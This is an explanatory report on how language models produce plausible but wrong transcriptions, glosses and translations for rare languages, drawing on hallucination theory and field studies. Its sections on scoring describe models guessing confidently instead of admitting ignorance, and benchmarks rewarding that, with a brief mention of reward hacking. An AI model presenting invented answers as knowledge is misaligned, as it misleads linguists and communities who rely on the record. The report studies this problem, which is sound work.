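# Plausible errors by language models in rare languages, and their effect on language documentation

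## Documenting a language, and the errors that models add

Language documentation means making a lasting record of a language: recordings of its speakers, transcripts, grammatical analysis, translations, a dictionary and a grammar. Much of it concerns languages that fewer and fewer children learn. In *Language documentation twenty-five years on*, Seifart, Evans and colleagues (2018) counted about 3,660 endangered languages, more than half of all living languages. They found not even a grammar sketch for about 2,750 living languages, endangered or not.

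Documenting a language is slow, and linguists have begun to do parts of the work with language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model will usually produce a transcript, analysis or translation on request, even if its training data contained little of the language, and the result often looks right but is wrong. This problem is worst for rare languages, which in this report means languages with little or no text or transcribed speech available for training, regardless of how many people speak them.

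### From recording to archive

A project on Nasal, a language of about 3,000 people in southwest Sumatra, follows the usual steps of language documentation. Linguists did not know of Nasal until 2007. Billings and McDonnell, with two co-authors from the Nasal community, describe the project in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *ComputEL 2025*, a volume of workshop papers on computing and endangered languages. Since 2017 the team has recorded conversations, cultural events and sessions in which speakers discuss the meanings of words. Transcribers from the community type out what they hear, one short stretch of speech at a time, and translate it into Indonesian. They do this in ELAN, a program that links each line of text to its place in the recording. Glossing comes later, in a second program, FLEx. It means splitting each word into morphemes (the smallest parts that carry meaning,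 such as a root or an ending) and writing under each one what it means or does.

Linguists then use the glossed and translated texts to write a dictionary and a grammar. The Nasal team is working on a dictionary. A grammar describes how the language works, from its sounds to its sentence structure, and often rests on fieldwork and long collaboration with native speakers, as Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *LINGGYM*. Its author supports each point with glossed sentences, so a wrong gloss can become evidence for a rule. Some linguists use "documentation" only for the recordings and their annotations, and call the grammar and dictionary "description". This report uses "documentation" for all of these, because a model can introduce errors into any of them.

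The last step is to deposit the materials in an archive. Austin (2022), in *Corpora and archiving in language documentation, description, and revitalisation*, describes an archive as a trusted repository that selects materials, preserves them, publishes a catalogue and controls access. The deposit includes metadata on who spoke, who made the recording, where and when, and on what terms others may use it. Austin considers websites inadequate because they are volatile and their files can become obsolete. Himmelmann (2006), in the opening chapter of *Essentials of Language Documentation*, describes the goal of documentation as "a record for generations and user groups whose identity is still unknown". Such users already exist in much of eastern Australia. Austin writes that some varieties there have no fluent speakers left, and that old notes and reports are the richest or only source for people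 who want to revive them. Mistakes in those notes can no longer be checked with a fluent speaker.

### How to read an interlinear gloss

Alper, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *CWoMP*, a paper on an automatic glossing system, illustrate the format with a sentence from Tsez, a language of the Caucasus:

| Line | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | T'ay | rił | łu | ragäλin |
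| Segmentation | t'ay | rił | łu | r-agi-a-λin |
| Gloss | from.here | butter | who.ERG | IV-lick-Q-QUOT |

The free translation, "Who licked the butter out of it?", forms the last line.

Most linguists follow conventions close to those in *Leipzig Glossing Rules*, by Comrie, Haspelmath and Bickel. Hyphens separate morphemes, and a word must have as many hyphens in the gloss as in the line above it. Lower-case words give ordinary meanings, and capitals give grammatical functions. A period joins two labels that belong to a single piece of the original. In Tsez, for instance, the single word for "from here" is glossed "from.here", and *łu* is glossed "who.ERG" because it means "who" and is in the ergative (ERG), the case for someone who does something to something else.

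Most of the analysis is in the fourth word, whose root is *agi*, "lick". Tsez has four noun classes, much as German has three genders, and the prefix *r-* makes the verb agree with "butter", a class IV noun. The suffix *-a* marks a question (Q), and the quotative suffix *-λin* (QUOT) marks the sentence as reported speech. The transcription has a single vowel, *ä*, where the segmentation has *i* followed by *a*, and an analyst has to know a fair amount of Tsez to separate the two.

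Comrie and colleagues describe glosses as "part of the analysis, not part of the data", and competent linguists can analyse the same word differently. Alper and colleagues give the English example of *leaves*, which one linguist might split as *leave-s*, keeping the written form, and another as *leaf-s*, restoring the root. Both analyses are valid, but if a program glossed the Tsez verb with III instead of IV, it would put butter in the wrong noun class. The hyphens would still match, III would still be a valid label, and the translation would still make sense, so a reader who doesn't know Tsez would have no reason to suspect the error.

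### Why the work is slow

Seifart and colleagues estimate that an hour of recorded speech takes between 40 and 100 hours to transcribe. Himmelmann (2018), in *Meeting the transcription challenge*, includes translation and writes that estimates below ten minutes of work per recorded minute are rare, while 150 or more is realistic for a complex conversation among several people. Shimoji (2026), who has long experience with Irabu, a language of Japan's southern Ryukyu Islands, estimates in *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* that fully glossed text takes about an hour per recorded minute. These practitioners' estimates cover different amounts of work, so they are hard to compare directly, but even the lowest implies that linguists have far more recordings than they have time to process.

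Transcribers spend little of that time typing. Those working on Nasal often listen to a single stretch of speech five or ten times. Himmelmann attributes this to speakers dropping and blurring sounds, so that a transcriber has to work out what someone meant to decide which words were there. Native speakers who help tend to paraphrase the recording instead of repeating it. They leave out hesitations and put in fuller verb forms that seem more correct to them. Two teams will therefore transcribe the same recording somewhat differently, which makes it harder to say what a machine's transcript should match.

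Many field recordings are never turned into glossed text because of the cost, according to Rice, von der Wense and Palmer (2025) in *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation*. The Nasal team alone has some 70 hours of sessions on word meanings waiting for transcription. When a language is endangered, time is also short. Shimoji points out that a linguist who spends an hour filling in routine glosses has one hour less to check the analysis with the remaining fluent speakers.

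Shimoji wants automation to do the preparatory work under a linguist's supervision, with the linguist still responsible for the result. Builders of glossing systems mostly agree. Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues (2026), in *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing*, warn that replacing human annotators entirely could result in erroneous documentation. Shandilya, Buchholz and Palmer (2026), in *GlossAssist*, present a tool in which a linguist accepts or rejects each gloss that a model proposes. But they worry that linguists in a long session under time pressure may accept compelling proposals without proper scrutiny. They have not yet run user studies to measure how often this happens.

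### What a language model does

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. During training, the model makes such predictions throughout a huge collection of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the piece that actually follows a higher probability next time. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary; the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Whisper, the speech recognition model that the Nasal team adapted, works the same way with a recording as extra input. Unless somebody has built in a dictionary lookup, the model can use only the patterns it learned in training and the material the user supplies with the request.

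Those patterns are rich for English, but a rare language is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the model's training data. Yang and colleagues note that English and a few other languages make up an overwhelming share of that data. Shimoji's Irabu corpus, the product of two decades of fieldwork, contains nearly an hour of speech. Its transcript is about 26 kilobytes, perhaps a dozen typed pages. AfriBERTa, a model for African languages that researchers describe as low-resource, was trained on just under a gigabyte of text, tens of thousands of times as much.

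A language model still generates text when it has little basis for predicting the next piece, because some piece is always the most probable. The output looks equally tidy whether that basis is weak or strong.

### What counts as a plausible error

A plausible error is output that looks correct to the person using it but is wrong about the language or the source. Watabe and Silberztein, in the same Association for Computational Linguistics volume as the Nasal paper, describe an obvious error and a plausible one in machine translation of Rromani, the Indo-Aryan language of the Rromani people. In April 2023, Facebook turned a Rromani holiday greeting into a jumble of French words and untranslated Rromani, which few people would rely on. In October 2024, Google Translate gave *thuli bakro* for "fat ewe". Both words exist and are in the right order, so a beginner could copy the phrase into an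 exercise book. But *thuli* is a feminine adjective and *bakro* is a masculine noun; the word for a ewe is *bakri*.

An unfamiliar form may also be perfectly good. "Daughter" is *ćhaj* in some Rromani dialects and *ćhej* in others. Nasal writers spell the word for "just" either *gauh* or *gawuh*, and both spellings are valid. Someone who has met only one variant may take the other for a model's invention, so a charge of error needs a speaker of the right variety behind it. (A translation that mixes two dialects in one sentence is another matter, since it may match nobody's speech.)

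Plausible errors overlap with what machine learning researchers call hallucination, output with no support in the input or in fact. Most of that research concerns false statements about the world, such as the wrong year for when linguists first noticed Nasal, which a reader can check against a published survey. If a chatbot invents a Nasal verb ending, the error is about the language itself, and there may be no published source to check it against. Some plausible errors involve no invention, such as *thuli bakro*, which combines two real words in a way the grammar rules out.

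An error that is obvious to a fluent speaker can seem plausible to someone who knows the language less well. Pirinen and Wiechetek, also in *ComputEL 2025*, tried an older version of ChatGPT as a grammar checker for North Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia. One sentence ran together two words meaning "in this way", and ChatGPT replaced them with *dáidnalaččat*, which is not a word. Elsewhere it explained, in good English, that a word meaning "empty-handed" meant "suddenly". They write that an expert might see through this, but that Sámi writers want a grammar checker mainly where their own spelling and grammar are incomplete. The people who have the most use for the tool are therefore the least able to catch its mistakes. This is also true of researchers in their first months of fieldwork and people learning a grandparent's language from a book.

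### Fluency and accuracy

Fluency is how natural the output sounds to a speaker of the language, and accuracy is how well it keeps the meaning of the source. People tend to judge accuracy by fluency, but output can have one without the other.

In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), native speakers graded over 7,000 answers by language models, in nine languages, to questions about scientific papers. They marked fluency and factual correctness separately. Factual correctness is different from accuracy to a source, but it raises the same problem. The models' main problem was factual errors in English, Spanish and French, but the language itself in Gujarati and Telugu. The comparison is rough, because the models were small and both the questions and the models differed between languages. It still contradicts the common assumption that a model's prose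 is always good and only its facts need checking. Gujarati and Telugu also have tens of millions of speakers and far more written text than Irabu.

Clumsy wording is a minor fault in most uses of a model, because readers can still get the right information from an awkward English sentence. It is more serious in language documentation, where the wording is itself the information being recorded. A sentence that no Tsez speaker would produce misleads readers of a Tsez grammar even if its meaning is clear, because they take it as evidence of how people talk.

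Fluency and accuracy also require different checks. A fluent speaker can judge fluency from the output alone, but needs the recording or source text to judge accuracy. A visiting researcher who reads only the English line of a machine translation can't make either check. The English will almost certainly be fluent, but its fluency is no evidence of what the Tsez speaker said.

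## Why training rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance

A language model can generate the words "I don't know", but it often generates a guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

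Kalai and his co-authors give a two-part explanation because developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a base model to predict text. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions usefully and, ideally, to make fewer false statements. The researchers argue that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards favour models that guess. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment on four newer models.

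### Writing text and judging it

A model can avoid ever making a false statement by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only reciting passages from error-free training text. The goal of pretraining is to predict new text, and both kinds of model do this badly, so the researchers had to show that a model that predicts well will also make errors.

They compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a plausible sentence is valid or an error. Half the test items are valid sentences, in the proportions of the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. A sentence counts as valid if its probability is above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but wrong sentences. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

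error in writing ≥ 2 × error in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The error in writing is the probability that the model's own output is wrong, and the error in judging is the share of test items it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The proof deals separately with wrong sentences above the cut-off and valid ones below it. A wrong sentence above the cut-off makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error in writing as to the error in judging. For valid sentences below the cut-off, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as real text does. The valid sentences there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to wrong sentences.

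A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak version of calibration, in which the sentences above the cut-off have about the same total probability under the model as in real text. Pretraining tends to produce this match. If the totals differed, scaling all those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment.

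The inequality holds for any kind of language model if the training text is free of errors and the set of plausible sentences is finite. Errors in the text would probably lead to more mistakes by the model. The inequality guarantees little if the model is badly calibrated, or if there are about as many valid sentences as wrong ones. It guarantees more when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

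### Facts seen only once

If a birthday is missing from the training text, a model cannot infer it from any pattern and can judge claims about it no better than chance. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already studied such facts, which they call arbitrary, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor must give sentences like this some probability because people write them, but a sentence of this kind that a model makes up is almost certainly false. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from a rule that a model can learn.

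Kalai and Vempala use Alan Turing's method to estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from the training data. Suppose a linguist transcribes 1,000 words of running speech, and 100 of them occur only once. Turing's estimate is that about one in ten of the next words will be new. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must produce false arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of training facts that occur exactly once, or higher.

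Their proof left out users' questions and answers of "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both and derives the result from the comparison of writing and judging. If 20% of birthday facts occur once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. With 99% probability, the full bound is

error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The bound assumes that each question has one correct answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that users ask each question as often as it appears in training.

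A model with a perfect memory could repeat all the once-seen facts correctly and would still err on the facts it never saw. "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, but a calibrated model gives it only as often as it appears in the training text. Reference works seldom contain it, because a lexicographer who doesn't know a word usually leaves it out without noting the gap.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how false output relates to calibration and to facts that appear only once in the training data. The relationship broadly held, but its strength varied so much with the model and the data that they advise against using the bound as an exact formula.

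### An invented word list

As an invented example, suppose a model's training data contain 2,000 statements, each about the meaning of one word in a rare language. They cover 900 words, of which 600 appear in one statement each and 300 account for the other 1,400 statements. The once-seen share, s, is the share of statements whose word appears in no other statement, which is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. If each word could plausibly have any of 1,000 meanings, 2/|E| is only 0.2%.

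With only 2,000 statements, the full bound guarantees no minimum error rate, so it doesn't show that the model must get at least 30% of questions wrong. The term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N comes to 180%, which pushes the minimum far below zero. The term drops below 100% only at about 8,000 statements. With a million statements and the same 30%, a perfectly calibrated model would have a guaranteed error rate of about 18%, but a language with that much material would hardly be rare.

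Turing's estimate still works for the small collection. A standard result that Kalai and colleagues cite puts the share of future questions about missing words within about 11 percentage points of 30%, with 95% confidence. If the model answers those questions by picking one of 1,000 meanings, nearly all its answers will be wrong. It is therefore reasonable to expect an overall error rate of around 30%, though this is not a guaranteed minimum.

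The estimate also treats the statements as a random sample of what people say about the language. A printed dictionary lists each word once by design, so if a model were trained on nothing else, the once-seen share would be 100% no matter how many words the dictionary lacked. Copying the dictionary to ten websites might not change that share, since people who build training collections try to remove duplicates.

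A fieldworker would probably see an error rate above 30%, because that figure applies to questions that follow the frequencies in the training data, and linguists tend to ask about words that existing sources lack. If the language had 6,000 words and the linguist's questions were spread evenly over them, 85% would be about words the model had never seen.

### Roots, rules and irregular forms

Kalai and colleagues discuss birthdays, book titles and spelling, so applying their account to rare languages is an inference. The account fits root words well. Nothing about the sound of the Tsez root *agi* suggests licking, so a model that has never seen the word can't work out its meaning. The model may find a similar word in a related language, which sometimes helps but can also mislead. Unsettled spelling, as with Nasal *gauh* and *gawuh*, should make errors more likely, because the bound assumes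 there is only one way to write each fact.

The bound from once-seen facts doesn't explain errors in regular inflection, such as Google Translate's *thuli bakro*, which pairs *thuli* with a masculine noun. A student of Rromani can learn from a handful of examples that *thuli* goes with feminine nouns, and can then apply the rule to nouns that no textbook pairs with it. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for a model to err where a rule decides the answer.

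The 2025 paper offers a different cause for errors like this one, which is that the model fits the pattern poorly. The model's design may be unable to represent the pattern, or training may have produced a bad approximation of it. The paper's example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the two before it. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same with "He", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

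Current models take in far more context, but they can still represent a word badly. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it may receive as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. A model could have similar trouble with a Tsez verb if it splits the verb at points other than morpheme boundaries. This explanation is a guess, and the paper gives no figure for how poorly a model would fit a language after training on an hour of transcribed speech.

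Many forms depend on both a rule and a memorised fact. In the Tsez sentence about butter, the prefix *r-* follows by rule from the noun's class, but a learner may have to memorise that butter belongs to class IV. A model could learn the agreement rule perfectly and still choose the wrong prefix. An irregular plural is also close to an arbitrary fact, since the rule gives the wrong form.

Kalai and Vempala add that errors are not statistically inevitable when a model has the source text, as in summarising, because it could check each statement against the source and discard the false ones. A model translating from Tsez also has the source text, but it can't check its translation without knowing Tsez vocabulary and grammar.

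### Scoring that makes guessing pay

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some false content.

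If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, guessing can only raise a model's score. A model choosing among 1,000 possible meanings gains a thousandth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who keep the version with the highest score will therefore tend to keep the one that guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

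Automatic translation scores that count the letters or words shared with a reference translation have a similar effect. A wrong translation usually shares a few, so it scores higher than a blank, which shares none.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for a model that is 40% or 80% likely to be right.

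| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried an equivalent rule on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models that declining would earn t points, rather than that wrong answers would lose points. All four models declined more questions as t rose. Offering GPT-5 half a point for declining raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18 on the scale where a wrong answer loses one point and declining earns nothing. But the models remained overconfident. When t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored below zero on the corresponding scales and would have done better by declining every question.

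The researchers also tested a simple filter, which has the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the question, the filter cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the researchers deducted a point for each wrong answer.

### Objections and replies

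Kalai and colleagues' bounds set a minimum error rate for calibrated base models, but post-training can disrupt calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. They state explicitly that the bounds don't show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. For a chatbot, the once-seen share is better read as an estimate of how much is missing from its training data. Whether the chatbot still answers when it lacks the information depends on post-training.

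The scoring argument also doesn't account for graders who can't recognise a wrong answer. *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, raises this point, although its author had read only the paper's abstract and introduction. If a grader can't tell a false birthday from a true one, post-training may reward the false one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models used as graders sometimes accept fluent fabrications. This is probably a bigger problem for rare languages, since very few raters could tell an invented Nasal verb ending from a real one.

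The LessWrong author also asks why, if benchmark scores reward guessing, leading models hallucinate less even as their scores rise. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination has fallen substantially but describe accuracy scores as a barrier to further progress. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so accuracy evidently isn't a developer's only concern.

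The theory also doesn't measure how much each of its two causes contributes. A model may lack the fact, or it may have learned that declining to answer earns no reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and his co-authors didn't separate the two experimentally. The difference matters for a rare language because better scoring could train a model to leave a gloss blank but couldn't supply the missing word.

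Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that better incentives would be enough. A model's confidence can be well calibrated on average without showing which of its answers are wrong. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time. Published tests of real models mostly give 70 to 85%. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At that rate, a linguist with 750 correct glosses in a batch of 1,000 would lose about 390 of them. Yona and her co-authors would rather have models give doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful.

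### Whether newer models decline more often

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The LessWrong author put the birthday question to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and both declined to give a date. DeepSeek's current chat model still made one up three times in a row, but it declined when the question expressly allowed it to say it didn't know. This is only one question, and it has been well known since the paper came out.

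Results from a much larger test suggest the opposite. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran a broad knowledge test on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to the website Live in the Future, the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest score until then. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining nearly nine times in ten. Yona and colleagues found a similar pattern in published results for a revised version of SimpleQA, where most leading models rarely declined to answer.

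None of these tests involved a rare language, but DeepSeek's change of behaviour suggests that a linguist who asks a chatbot for glosses could take the easy precaution of listing "unknown" among the permitted answers.

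## What a model falls back on when the input is unfamiliar

When a model guesses at a Tsez word, its wrong answers tend to resemble something common in its training data. Some follow from the text the model has already written, which can affect the output more than a source text the model can barely interpret. Others come from a better-known language, often a relative or neighbour of the one the user asked for.

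### How the preceding text can outweigh the source

When a model translates or transcribes, each piece of its output depends on the source and on the pieces before it. If x is the source and y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of the output y, the probability of the whole output is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, splits each factor into two parts:

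P(next piece | source, text so far) ∝ P(next piece | text so far) × P(source | text so far, next piece)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be scaled so that the probabilities of all candidates add up to 1. The first part is how well a candidate continues the text, regardless of the source. The second is how well the source fits that candidate. A model doesn't compute the two separately, but the split helps explain its output when it has learned little about the source language. The second part is then nearly the same for every candidate, so their ranking depends mostly on the first.

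In an invented example, two models are translating the Tsez question "Who licked the butter out of it?" and have written "Who". Suppose the next word can only be "licked", "ate" or "took". One model has learned the root *agi*, "lick", so it treats the source as 100 times as likely if the next word is "licked" as it would be with either of the other words. The other model was trained on very little Tsez and treats the source as only twice as likely if the next word is "licked".

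| Next word | From English alone | Model that has learned the root | Model that has barely seen Tsez |
|---|---|---|---|
| licked | 2% | 67% | 4% |
| ate | 60% | 20% | 59% |
| took | 38% | 13% | 37% |

A wrong verb then changes which nouns are likely. Suppose that, going by English alone, "Who licked the" continues with "spoon" 60% of the time and "butter" 40%, while "Who ate the" continues with "bread" or "cake" 45% of the time each and "butter" 10%. The source sentence raises the odds of "butter" by the same factors as before, 100 in the first model and 2 in the second. Multiplying the verb and noun probabilities gives "Who licked the butter" a 66% chance in the first model and 2% in the second. "Who ate the cake", which is just as fluent, has a chance of under 1% in the first model and 24% in the second.

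### Fluent translations of unfamiliar text

Researchers first documented this behaviour in translation between large European languages. In 2017, neural translation systems, which work by the formula above, were replacing phrase-based systems, which assembled translations from stored word and phrase pairs. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on one type of text and tested them on another. The German film subtitle *Schaue um dich herum* means "Look around you". A neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." A phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless.

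Too little training text had a similar effect. A neural system trained on about 377,000 English words and their Spanish translations rendered "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as Spanish for "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". The output reads like an official document but is unrelated to the source. Most language documentation projects have far less text.

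*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) describes a neural translation system as a language model of the target language that takes the source into account but has no mechanism to ensure it covers all of it. The study compared a neural system with a phrase-based one, both trained on German and English medical text. On other kinds of text, 35% of the neural system's translations were at least partly fluent but inadequate, against 4% of the phrase-based system's. On medical text, the figures were 2% and 1%. They come from one person's judgement of 100 sentences per type of text, but the gap on unfamiliar text is large. An automatic score based on shared word sequences rated the two systems almost equally on the unfamiliar text, because the phrase-based system was less fluent but more accurate.

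They also trained a system to translate German into Romansh, which about 40,000 people in Switzerland speak. The training data was 100,000 sentence pairs of mostly legal text. The system's score fell from 52.5 on legal text to 18.9 on blog posts. Documentary collections can be just as lopsided, for example if most of the recordings are folk tales.

*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) points to a difference between training and use to explain why the source doesn't pull a translation back on course after a bad start. In training, the model always continues a correct translation, while in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that a model trained on medical text gave to correct translations of unfamiliar sentences and to random medical sentences. The correct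 translations were clearly more probable only for the first few words, after which the two were about equally probable. A training method that scores whole translations produced by the model cut hallucinations from 33–35% to 26–29%, so the mismatch between training and use explains part of the problem but not most of it.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured how much each prediction depended on the source and how much on the preceding output. In the English–French systems it studied, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. It dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the start of the translation with random text, even a single piece. Systems trained on more sentence pairs relied more on the source. This suggests that reliance on the preceding output should be greatest where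 data are scarcest, although the smallest training set in the study had a million pairs.

These systems were small by today's standards, and their input was unfamiliar in topic rather than language. They show how a fluent but unrelated translation can arise, but not how often a current chatbot will produce one when translating from Tsez. Newer models still produce some translations from rare languages that are unrelated to the source text, and speech recognition models sometimes output sentences when the audio is silent.

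### Five words in 1,419 language varieties

Language models make errors in English output because they have learned strong expectations about English. Their training data contains little text from which to learn such expectations about a rare language, so when a user asks for output in one, they often use words from another language instead.

Nguyen and Anderson (2023), in *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?*, tested this on an unusually wide range of languages. They asked GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI built the first ChatGPT, for the words for "eye", "fire", "sun", "moon" and "water" in 1,419 language varieties and checked its answers against published word lists, allowing for differences in spelling. They also gave it the words and asked for their meanings.

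| Number correct out of five | Varieties, when asked for the word | Varieties, when asked for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,209 | 1,272 |
| 1 | 89 | 62 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | 17 |
| 4 | 29 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 29 |

GPT-3 gave no correct word in 85% of the varieties. Many of its answers were real words from the wrong language, usually a larger one in the same family. For Austronesian languages, the family that includes Nasal, it most often gave Indonesian words, and for Niger-Congo languages in Africa it most often gave Swahili.

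A wrong word could also come from an unrelated language. When asked for "moon" in Hawaiian, the model answered *lua*, the Portuguese word, instead of *mahina*. It correctly translated *mahina* as "moon" when given the word, so recognising a word and producing it are separate abilities.

Nguyen and Anderson then tried back-translation, asking GPT-3 to translate its own answers back into English. In 608 varieties, at least one answer came back with the intended meaning, although only 210 varieties had any correct word. An Indonesian word passes this test easily because GPT-3 can translate it, so back-translation can make a borrowed word look right.

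The model did even worse at naming the language of a word, with no correct answers across 1,350 varieties. It labelled most words from Pama-Nyungan, Australia's largest language family, as Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Other answers included Pig Latin and Sindarin, one of Tolkien's invented languages. In 40 cases it answered that the word did not exist. These answers are false statements about the language, even if they may look cautious, and a speaker could reasonably take them as an insult.

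The test had only five words, and some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable because the list may omit valid synonyms. OpenAI replaced this model long ago.

### Kannada in Tulu and German in Bavarian

Newer models still borrow words from larger related languages. Tulu, a Dravidian language of India's southwest coast, has over two million speakers but little text online, while Kannada, a related language spoken nearby, has much more. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) instructed three models to reply in Tulu, written in Latin letters. Between 75% and 82% of the replies contained at least one word from a list of 50 common Kannada words. For "I", the models often wrote Kannada *naanu* instead of Tulu *yān*.

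Some borrowing is acceptable. Three native speakers judged most loanwords for things like computers to be natural, but consistently rejected *naanu* because Tulu has its own word.

Devadiga and Chopra argue that Kannada words are so much more frequent in the training data that an instruction to use Tulu shifts the model's word probabilities only slightly. They didn't measure those probabilities, but the effect of more specific instructions fits their explanation. Adding notes on Tulu grammar to the prompt cut the share of replies containing any of 50 listed Kannada words to 28–35%. Banning those words and supplying Tulu equivalents cut it to 10–15%, and the full prompt, which included examples and a final checklist, cut it to 5–7%. The score covers only the 50 listed words, so the replies could still contain other Kannada words and Kannada sentence patterns.

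Bavarian is close enough to Standard German that a model can convert much of a sentence word by word. In *Construction-Based Reduction of Translationese for Low-Resource Languages*, Lin, Thaler and colleagues (2025) adapted a Llama model to translate German into Bavarian and found two kinds of error. The model lacked vocabulary, translating German *Kuchen* ("cake") as *Kuchel* ("kitchen") instead of *Kuacha*. It also kept to German phrasing, although Bavarian allows constructions that German doesn't, such as the doubled article in *a recht a fidel Buam* (roughly "a quite a jolly boy").

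Lin and colleagues point out that German-like Bavarian may be correct, since speakers move towards Standard German in formal settings. The problem is that the model uses only this formal register, so a collection of its sentences would suggest that Bavarian has no doubled article.

Correcting the imbalance introduced a different error. The researchers inserted doubled articles into sentences and trained a second version of the model on them. Two native speakers, both members of the team, preferred its output in 103 of 141 test sentences. But the speakers found 28 of its 70 grammatically correct doubled articles questionable in context, including one in a dry sentence about the hash sign in a command prompt.

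Some failures are easier to spot than *Kuchel*. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) asked several models for one sentence in Bavarian. Most of the freely available models wrote gibberish, and Google's Gemma-2 wrote what the paper calls pseudo-Bavarian. Only EuroLLM-9B, a model built for European languages, produced a natural sentence. A German speaker from outside Bavaria would probably reject the gibberish but might accept the pseudo-Bavarian.

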